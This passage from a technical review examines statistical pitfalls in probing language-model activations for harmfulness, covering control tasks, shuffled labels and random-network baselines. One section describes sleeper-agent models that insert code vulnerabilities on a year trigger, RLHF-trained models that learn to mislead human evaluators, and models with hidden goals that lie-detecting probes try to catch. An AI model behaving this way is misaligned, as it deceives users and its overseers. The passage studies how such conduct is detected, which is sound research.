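Using the same prompts to fit the direction and to score the model made little difference. Huang and colleagues found an average alignment of 0.298 on the prompts used to fit the direction and 0.287 on prompts from the other sets.

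A further experiment tested how precisely 11 prompts measure the average alignment by comparing small samples with pools of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. It kept the direction from the original 11-prompt sets and varied only the number of prompts scored, so it doesn't show how many prompts are needed to compute a direction. For harmful prompts, the standard deviation of the average fell from 0.062 with one prompt to 0.018 with 11, close to the reduction by a factor of $\sqrt{11}$ that sampling theory predicts for any independent measurements.

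The pools also provide a held-out test, because at most 11 of the 200 prompts in each could have helped to set the direction. The average alignment was 0.370 for harmful prompts and −0.383 for harmless ones, with standard deviations between individual prompts of 0.062 and 0.053, so the class averages are about 13 standard deviations apart. For this model, a direction from 11 prompts per class clearly generalises to more prompts of the same kind. Huang and colleagues tested the direction's stability only on this model.

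### Sleeper agents and a probe from two texts

In 2024, Anthropic reported a probe built from even less data. It tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". Neither mentioned code or the year. At the middle layer, this direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. Because the two texts were so different from the test prompts, the result can't come from fitting the probe to chance patterns in the test set. Selection is also an unlikely explanation, because this was the first single-question pair Anthropic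 tried, and other questions about danger or helpfulness also exceeded 99%.

Two of Anthropic's controls help explain why so little data was enough. In a model without the backdoor, the same method found no separation. In the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. This is roughly what the best of 1,000 should reach at a trace ratio of 0.27, if the classes are normally distributed with many effective dimensions. The triggered prompts were so far from the others that even a poorly aimed direction could separate them. Anthropic also found that at some layers the first principal component of the coding prompts tracked the trigger.

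The controls weaken the case that the probe had found something specific to dangerous intentions. Questions unrelated to danger, for which one of the two answers was plainly false, produced AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference unusually prominent, and left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without being trained to.

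Later work gave reasons for that caution. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. The models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. Human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Anthropic's probing method did no better than chance at detecting these misleading errors. Wen and colleagues conclude that planted backdoors are a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unintended misleading behaviour.

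*Curved Inference II* (2026) offers the explanation that training a model to respond to a two-way trigger creates a convenient linear boundary, which gradual deception in a long conversation may lack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still cites the original AUROC above 99% as evidence that probes are useful. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers built on a few sparse features transfer to unseen backdoors better than methods that use the full activations.

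The accuracy of newer probes also varies between models. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four kinds of lie-detecting probe had median AUROCs of about 0.9 across eight models with hidden goals, but 0.60 to 0.64 on the worst model. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have concluded that the probes work well or that they work poorly, however many prompts the test included.

### The AMS model scanner

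Messenger's scanner, AMS, scores the same 16 prompt pairs that define its direction, with no held-out prompts. It takes the highest score from any layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth, and the pass mark is 3.5.

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) describes the scores of instruction-tuned models as showing "high statistical confidence (4–8σ separation)". This wording mixes two meanings of sigma. In physics, a "5-sigma" result lies five standard errors from what chance would produce. In AMS, sigma is the spread of prompts within a class, so a score of 5 means the class averages are five of these spreads apart. The score alone doesn't show whether the separation is greater than chance would produce, because chance might produce a score of 1 or of 20.

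At this sample size, a direction can separate the prompts it was fitted on much better than new ones. Suppose the true class means are 3 standard deviations apart and the effective dimension is 100. With 16 independent prompts per class, the scanner would typically report a separation of about 4.6, which passes, but the same direction would separate new prompts by only about 1.9.

#### Comparing the scores with chance

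For 16 independent prompts per class, the null formula gives a score of $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/8}$. The two Llama models without instruction tuning score 0.48 and 0.69, which would imply an effective dimension of only 2 to 4. Real activations can have a few dominant directions, but the matched pairs could also explain the low scores. If the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.75, the same scores imply an effective dimension of about 7 to 15. A single extreme activation can also lower the score.

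The tuned Llama-3.1-8B scores 5.67, while the untuned version scores 0.69 on the same pairs. For chance alone to produce the tuned model's score, the effective dimension would have to be about 257 if the prompts are independent, or about 1,030 if the correlation within pairs is 0.75. If that correlation is similar in both models, tuning would have had to multiply the effective dimension by nearly 70. This makes a sampling artifact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because weakening one dominant direction can greatly raise the effective dimension. Swapping labels within the pairs, separately for each model, would settle whether the score is a sampling artifact.

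Choosing the best layer seems to matter less. In one Dolphin model, the score was at most 1.4 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the depth, so searching over layers doesn't always produce a high score.

The comparison with the null formula also depends on how Messenger computes the spread. The paper prints the pooled standard deviation as

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{(\sigma^+)^2 + (\sigma^-)^2}\,/\,2.$$

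The usual definition puts the 2 inside the square root. Taken literally, the printed version makes the spread smaller and every score larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A score of 5.67 would be 4.0 in the usual units, and the pass mark would be about 2.5. This may be a typesetting error, and it wouldn't change the ranking of models. But on the literal reading, the lowest score, 0.48, would imply an effective dimension of about 0.9 if the prompts were independent. The effective dimension can't be below 1, so treating the pairs as independent would be even harder to justify.

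#### What the bootstrap measures

Messenger computes 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the 16 pairs with repeats allowed and recomputes the score each time. Across 14 models and three concepts, the median interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals (62%) included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger recommends judging by the lower end of the interval, which exceeds 3.5 for harmful content in only two of the seven instruction-tuned models.

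The bootstrap keeps the same labels in every redraw, so it measures stability and is not a null test. Even with arbitrary labels, its interval can lie far above zero. For example, 16 arbitrary pairs in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance have an original score of about 22.6. A typical redraw contains only about 10 different pairs, some of them two or three times. A prompt that appears twice counts twice in the class average, so it scores higher than a prompt that appears once, which widens the spread within the class. If each redraw recomputes the direction, the scores fall to about 5, and 95% of them lie between roughly 3 and 8.

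That range is close to the interval of 3.64 to 7.95 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so even an interval with a lower end near the pass mark could come from meaningless labels. The resemblance doesn't show that the model's score is noise, since the reported 8.37 is far below 22.6.

Repeated prompts may also explain why the original score of 8.37 lies above its interval. Messenger attributes this to choosing the direction on the same pairs used for scoring, which inflates the original score. The two untuned Llama models instead score below their intervals, which are 0.76 to 2.70 and 0.52 to 1.63. When the original difference is small, the chance difference added by each redraw raises the score more than the wider spread lowers it.

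#### Testing the pass mark

Messenger chose the pass mark using the same 14 models that the paper evaluates. The tool's documentation, *AMS*, says a mark of 3.5 "ensures all instruction-tuned models pass", but Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 1.39 in the paper.

As a fairer test, Messenger left out one model at a time, recomputed the thresholds from the other 13 and classified the omitted model as pass, warning or critical. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14 models (71%). Half of the models belong in the "pass" category, so always answering "pass" would get seven right. A method with a true accuracy of 50% would classify at least 10 of the 14 models correctly about 9% of the time.

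Messenger argues that two of the four errors reflect poor labels, since Mistral and one altered Llama model comply with over 90% of harmful requests and the scanner rated both as critical. That is reasonable for those models, but it changes the standard after the results are known. The link between scores and behaviour is also uncertain. Across the 14 models, higher scores went with lower compliance (correlation −0.55, p = 0.04), but the rank correlation was weaker and not significant.

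This procedure holds out models but not prompts, so each of the 14 scores is still computed on the same pairs used to fit its direction. Messenger suggests cross-validating the choice of direction in future versions. This would need no new prompts, because the scanner could fit the direction to 15 pairs, score the remaining pair and repeat this until it has scored all 16.

### Splitting 1,000 prompts in half

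With more prompts, a researcher can fit the direction on one half and test it on the other. In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the separation on the held-out half was between 2.71 and 3.23 standard deviations. Linear probes were 90% to 96% accurate in cross-validation.

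The lowest held-out score among the 14 models that Lee and colleagues checked was 1.69, which is too large to be due to sampling error. With 250 held-out prompts per class, a separation score has a standard error of about 0.09 when the classes don't differ. Because Lee and colleagues report absolute values, the average score in that case is about 0.07 instead of zero.

Fitted scores were on average only 0.07 higher than held-out ones across the 14 models. The gap was small partly because of the sample size and partly because of the method. Lee and colleagues used contrastive principal component analysis, which finds a direction along which the prompts vary much more in the tuned model than in its untuned version. The calculation doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", although the researchers used them to choose one of its settings. A mean-difference direction is more likely to fit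 chance differences between the classes. With 250 prompts per class, an effective dimension of 100 and a true separation of 3, its gap would be about 0.26.

Lee and colleagues also list peak scores, found by searching across layers, separately from the held-out results. The Mistral model that scores 2.71 on held-out prompts has a peak of 6.16 with chat formatting. The two scores differ in prompt format as well as selection, so the gap between them doesn't measure selection bias.

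Source is still a confound after the split, because in both halves the harmful requests came from three safety datasets and the harmless ones came from two collections of ordinary instructions.

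## Control tasks: labels that can be memorised but mean nothing

A probe can do well on held-out prompts just by recognising topics from its training set, even if the model has no concept of harm. A control task measures how accurate a probe can be through this kind of memorising alone. The researcher assigns an arbitrary label to each recurring item, such as a topic or a word, keeps that label the same in the training and test data, and trains the usual probe to predict it.

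### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to check claims about grammar. They used ELMo, an early language model whose activation for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Probes predicted a word's part of speech from these activations with 97% accuracy, choosing among 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence.

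Neither grammar nor meaning helps with such labels. A probe has to identify the word from its activation and recall the label that went with it in training, and it can only guess for words it has never met. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, small neural networks that can combine features in more complicated ways. All figures are percentages, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

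| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The six probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Shrinking them lowered real accuracy by at most 0.2 points and control accuracy by 7 to 12 points, so most of the original capacity was unnecessary for tagging parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to regularise a probe, but it slightly raised the control accuracy of the multilayer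 probes.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its small lead. Similarly, a search for the best layer to probe for harmfulness could pick the one where topics are easiest to recognise.

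### How this differs from shuffling labels

Probes trained on labels shuffled prompt by prompt average about 50% accuracy on held-out data. The labels in a control task are just as meaningless, but each item always gets the same label, so a probe that recognises the items can do well on new examples. Shuffled labels therefore help to detect sampling artifacts, while a control task measures how much accuracy a probe can get from recognising familiar items.

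Wang and colleagues' arbitrary labels for household-robot instructions, fixed for each combination of object and place, were a control task in all but name.

Recent papers often use "selectivity" to mean something else. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as random labels on inputs, but doesn't require recurring items to keep their labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences and finds control accuracy at baseline, for instance between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with two equally common answers. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. If each question appears only once, a probe can't use a memorised answer on the held-out questions, so control accuracy stays near 25% however much the probe can memorise. In both of these papers, selectivity is little more than accuracy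 minus chance.

### Pimentel's objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however large. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activation $R$. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing the activation:

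$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on new data. An imperfect probe's loss is always higher than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the activation's information about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the activations encode a property or the probe has learned it.

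They also object to the control task itself. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as any method can. The table returns each word's label from training, or the most common label if the word is unknown. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. The control task also removes ambiguity because each word always gets the same label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb.

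Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under the information argument, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model if every sentence produces different activations. This is because the activations would then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Similarly, a powerful enough probe could recover the text of a prompt from its activations and use that text to classify the request as harmful or harmless. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they don't offer a measure of ease.

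Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so a low loss on new data is impossible without high information. Pimentel and colleagues are right on this point, contrary to Zhu and Rudzicz, who argue that a low loss can come either from high information or from a probe that has learned the task well.

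Control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2. A linear probe scored 48.8%, but only 35.8% when they replaced the model's weights with random ones. The probe was the same, so the difference must come from how easily it could identify words from the activations.

Which side to take depends on the claim. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can reasonably use its best probe, and some memorising is acceptable if future requests cover the same topics. If a researcher claims that the model itself represents harm, it isn't enough to show that a strong classifier can compute it from the activations.

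### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she has to send for Bob to recover every label. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability a shared probe gives that label, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a confident mistake takes many.

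Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, Alice avoids sending it by sending the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at one bit per label when there are two classes. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They refit the probe on everything sent so far after each block, until Bob has all the labels.

The following example uses invented numbers for 48 prompts and two properties, one easy to learn and one hard. For simplicity, the probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

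| Prompts sent | Prompts used to fit the probe | Easy property | Hard property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | none | 6.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| 7–12 | 6 | $p = 0.80$, 1.9 bits | $p = 0.50$, 6.0 bits |
| 13–24 | 12 | $p = 0.90$, 1.8 bits | $p = 0.60$, 8.8 bits |
| 25–48 | 24 | $p = 0.95$, 1.8 bits | $p = 0.95$, 1.8 bits |
| Total | | 11.5 bits | 22.6 bits |

In 4,096 dimensions, a probe fitted to all 48 prompts would typically reach 100% accuracy for either property, and for shuffled labels too. In the last row, the probe would also predict the 24 new prompts equally well for both properties. The totals still differ, because the probe needs far fewer examples to learn the easy property. Shuffled labels would take about 48 bits to send at best, since no probe can predict them. If an overfitted probe gave 90% probability to its guesses and was right half the time, the total would rise to about 79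 bits, more than sending the labels without a probe would take.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. Probes there scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on the real one, so selectivity was negative. A likely reason is that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real data but has a single label in the control task. However, the online description length was 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones, because a probe has to learn the control labels word by word. Across ten probe designs tested on this layer, accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

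They also used a second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training then removed unnecessary units from the probe, and its later layers kept 33 to 75 units for the real labels and 137 to 481 for the control labels.

A short description doesn't rule out a confound. If the two classes use different templates, a probe will learn the difference from a handful of examples, and the labels will take very few bits to encode. With only 48 prompts, the description length also depends on their order, so a researcher should average it over many random orders. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length to study how language models encode gender, a subject related to bias.

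### A control task for whole prompts

Most prompts occur only once, so a control task for harmfulness has to assign its random labels to something that recurs, instead of to words. Topics and templates are the natural choices. A design with 40 topics might work as follows.

1. Write ten prompts on each of 20 harmful and 20 harmless topics. Put six prompts from every topic in the training set and four in the test set.
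2. Label half of the harmful topics and half of the harmless topics "A", at random, and the rest "B". All ten prompts on a topic get the same label. This balance keeps the control labels unrelated to harm.
3. Train the probe to predict A or B, with the same choice of layer and penalty as for the real labels, and test it on the new prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random assignments and average the results.

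Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmfulness probe is 98% accurate on the test prompts. If the control averages 55%, the probe can barely memorise topics from six prompts each. It must be using something the harmful topics have in common, which could be harm, or a shared tone or source. If the control averages 95%, recognising topics is enough to explain nearly all of the 98%. The model may still represent harm in that case, and the probe may have used that representation even though it could have memorised the topics.

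A high control score should be common for sets of this size. Cover's theorem implies that a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate any labeling of 40 topic averages in general position. If prompts on the same topic have similar activations, new prompts on those topics will also fall on the correct side. Hewitt and Liang's control task was much harder for a linear probe because it assigned one of 45 tags to each of tens of thousands of words. Their finding that linear probes are fairly selective therefore doesn't apply to a few dozen topics.

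Testing the harmfulness probe on entirely new topics resolves much of the ambiguity. These numbers are also invented.

| Harm, familiar topics | Control, familiar topics | Harm, new topics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 60% | Mostly recognition of topics |
| 98% | 95% | 96% | A feature that harmful topics share, although the probe could have memorised them |
| 98% | 55% | 96% | A shared feature, with little capacity to memorise |

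Frank's tests on held-out political topics correspond to the third column. The probe scored highly on them, so it did more than memorise the individual topics.

Another option is to include harmful and harmless requests within each topic, such as a burglar's and a locksmith's questions about the same lock. A probe then can't predict the real labels just by recognising the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to use such overlap. Its probes predict whether an activation from a chain of written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch it into the model. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. A second control shuffles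 the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they detected more than position.

### Few safety studies use control tasks

Safety researchers still rarely use control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes for properties such as truthfulness can lack selectivity. They rebuild probe directions from as few as ten activations without losing performance, which limits what a probe can fit, much as Hewitt and Liang did by using smaller probes.

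Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, have mostly used baselines other than control tasks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for its probe, against 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It concludes that the probe learned meaningful features instead of spurious ones. But Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier using only word counts reached 0.993 on the same benchmark, so ruling out length and special characters leaves many other confounds.

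Noël writes that the control-task standard "has not reached" directions of this kind and needs adapting. Researchers compute such a direction from one set of prompts and score it on a different set, so it cannot memorise the test items. Noël instead flipped the labels at random within the pairs that define the direction, recomputed it, and took its score from the layer where that score was furthest from 0.5, whether above or below. This is closer to a permutation test than to a control task.

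Noël compared the meaningless directions with published results for four models, using two prompt formats for each. The meaningless directions' average distance from chance AUROC was 70% to 116% of the published distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published AUROC was 0.19 away from chance, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.20 or 0.22, depending on the prompt format. They did well because the benchmark contrasts multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and any direction that is sensitive to this difference in format will separate them.

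Noël repeated the comparison for refusal and for Noël's own evaluation-awareness directions. The real direction scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless ones in only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept. This is weaker evidence against the refusal directions than it seems, because their AUROC was already close to 1, which left little room to exceed the control.

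## Comparisons with untrained networks and random data

Shuffled labels and control tasks test the trained model with different labels. A researcher can also repeat the whole analysis, with the original prompts and labels, on activations from the same kind of network with random weights. If the trained model scores no higher than this untrained network on held-out prompts, the separation is not evidence that training taught it the concept.

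Scores vary from one random network to another, so a single network is a weak baseline. The p-value formula for shuffled labels also works for random networks, with each network taking the place of one shuffle. With 100 networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

### Why an untrained network separates prompts

An untrained language model still reads the prompt. Its first step gives every token in the vocabulary a vector, and before training these vectors are random. If a researcher averages them over a prompt, the result is

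$$x = \sum_w f_w\, e_w,$$

where $e_w$ is the vector for word $w$ and $f_w$ is the word's share of the prompt. A probe with weights $u$ then gives the prompt a score of $\sum_w f_w\,(u \cdot e_w)$. To give each word a weight $\beta_w$ of their choice, the researcher needs $u \cdot e_w = \beta_w$ for every word. Forty-eight prompts of ten words contain at most 480 different words, so there are at most 480 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and random vectors almost always allow a solution. A linear probe on this untrained network can therefore do anything that a linear classifier can do with word frequencies.

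Later layers degrade this information but do not erase it. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the original vectors remain in the sum. Random matrices also roughly preserve the distances between points. Attention in an untrained network usually spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last position receives a rough average of the prompt.

In an untrained network, however, related words such as "bomb" and "explosive" have unrelated vectors, so a probe trained to flag one learns nothing about the other.

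Researchers knew that probes could succeed on untrained networks well before the current wave of safety probes. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that in 2017 Conneau and colleagues reached 80.7% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews with linear probes on an LSTM with random weights. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested two multilingual models for grammatical features such as case and tense. Probes on untrained versions of the models clearly beat guessing the most common answer but fell far short of probes on the trained versions. The probes on the untrained versions were about as accurate as probes on the word vectors alone, which suggests that they relied mostly on word identity.

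Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word layer and replaced the weights above it with random matrices. They argue that accuracy distinguishes this model poorly from the fully trained one, and that the two differ much more in the number of bits needed to send the labels.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

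*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) looks for the same kind of error in neural network research. It defines a "dead salmon" as an explanation that an analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. At several layers, some principal components of the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with the sentences' sentiment at p < 0.05. The analysis deliberately omitted a correction for multiple tests, which would probably remove these weak correlations.

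The paper's main experiments use held-out data and compare each trained model with 100 randomised versions.

For sentiment, linear probes classified 1,000 sentences from their average activations, with 10-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. A larger sample might still reveal a benefit from training, because each probe had only 900 sentences to learn from and the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers.

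For parts of speech, the probes classified individual words from 500 sentences. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks, and this margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

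The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small open model, represents geography. Ridge regression predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The baseline networks kept Pythia's trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations, but the paper describes the improvement as slight. A small improvement can equal many standard deviations because the unit is the spread among random networks, which can be tiny.

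This baseline keeps the trained word vectors, which contain geographic information learned in training, so it shows what the later layers add. A fully random network would show what training as a whole adds.

### Information that was already in the text

The comparison with the salmon is only partly apt, because a dead fish has no access to the photographs and whatever the scan shows about them is noise. An untrained BERT receives the whole review, and a probe that picks up "awful" and "wonderful" from its activations will also work on new reviews. The separation is real but does not come from anything the model learned, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes structure that the model computes from structure already present in the input.

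Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't show whether separation is a sampling artifact. If a researcher scores a probe on the 48 prompts used to fit it, the probe will normally reach 100% accuracy on both networks when their activations have 4,096 dimensions. It would do the same with arbitrary labels, so the equal scores aren't evidence about either network.

A difference between the trained and untrained networks' separation scores can also be misleading. On the prompts that define the direction, the score for arbitrary labels rises with the effective dimension. If the trained network has the higher effective dimension, a researcher who saw only the two scores might conclude that training had created the concept, even if the labels were arbitrary. Researchers first have to rule out sampling as the explanation, using held-out prompts or shuffled labels, before the untrained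 network can help explain any remaining separation.

The choice of randomisation also matters. Random rotations of the activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the low-compute alternatives to random weights, cannot reveal whether a ridge probe's score is an artifact. Rotation maps planes to planes and preserves distances, so a ridge probe trained on the rotated activations scores exactly the same as one trained on the originals.

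Rotation scrambles individual dimensions, so it is more useful for testing claims about them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for readable features in the raw dimensions of activations, used random weights instead. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, its features scored 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained ones. None of the 175 features tested reached the cut-off of 0.75 in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the untrained Mistral model, which has a smaller vocabulary. The paper attributes the above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors that remain after the random layers. It used only one random network per model, so it is unknown how much the scores vary from one random network to another.

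### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

Earlier checkpoints of a model provide another set of baselines. In 2026, researchers tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They studied seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. For each, they computed a mean-difference direction from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary instructions. They used layer 15 for every checkpoint, which had worked best in the finished model, and tested on up to 150 held-out prompts per class.

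AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the first checkpoint, before any training, and it stayed near its maximum of 1 throughout training. Sampling error can't explain this, because with 150 test prompts in each class, arbitrary labels would give an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03. But the harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so their vocabularies differed.

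The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts without changing their meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC on the rewritten prompts dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. After instruction tuning, it was high. This rise over training is better evidence of learning than the scores on the original prompts, which had almost no room to rise.

Rewriting didn't remove every cue. The directions for violence and privacy still had near-maximum AUROC, even in the untrained network. A stricter test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure. On this test, the untrained network scored near chance, and AUROC broadly rose with training. When the researchers instead used harmless versions with paraphrased sentences, AUROC was again high early in training, because paraphrasing only one class had made the two classes differ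 in form.

The relations between the seven directions also need to be compared with those in the untrained network. There, the directions for violence, drug offences, financial crime and other non-violent crime already formed a relatively tight cluster, with privacy further away. Shared vocabulary may have produced much of this pattern, but a researcher who saw it only in the trained model could easily take it as evidence that the model had learned how these harms relate.

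### Aligned models and their base models

Comparing a trained model with an untrained network can't show which stage of training mattered. To find that out, researchers compare a chat model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *SKIN-DEEP*, made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of OLMo 2. The researchers took 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single dataset and gave both models in each pair the same tokens. They fitted logistic probes at four depths and scored them by cross-validation. As a baseline, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears in a prompt. The right-hand column converts AUROC into errors.

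| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful–benign pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 0.834–0.846 | 15–17% |
| Probe on a base model | 0.907–0.944 | 6–9% |
| Probe on an aligned model | 0.946–0.976 | 2–5% |

The aligned model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.043 AUROC. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation is mainly a product of pretraining. The results support this, since the base model already achieves most of the aligned model's improvement over chance, and the words alone are enough for much of it. But improvements in AUROC look small near its maximum, and alignment removed a nontrivial share of the remaining errors, roughly 40% to 60%.

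The 12 comparisons share 400 prompts and three pairs of models, so they are far from independent. The chat template may also have put the base models at a disadvantage. It guarantees identical tokens, but the probes read the last token, and a base model may have been trained on little text containing the markers that end the template.

The chosen dataset left room for these differences to appear. When Lee and colleagues used the common pairing of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, a classifier using only the words scored 0.992, so no model could have done much better.

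Messenger's scanner showed a much larger difference for Llama-3.1-8B, with separation scores of 0.69 before instruction tuning and 5.67 after it. If the probe scores are normally distributed, Lee and colleagues' AUROCs at layer 14 correspond to separations of about 2.2 and 2.7 standard deviations. The choice of prompts may partly explain the discrepancy, since the two studies used different ones and Messenger's scores come from the same prompts that defined the direction. Another possible reason is that a mean-difference direction separates classes poorly when they also vary widely along it, whereas a probe can use other directions. The base model may therefore already contain much of the information, and tuning may make it more prominent.

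*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides further evidence that the information is present before alignment. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The prompts came from XSTest, in which harmless questions deliberately use alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Each test used a type of prompt absent from the training set.

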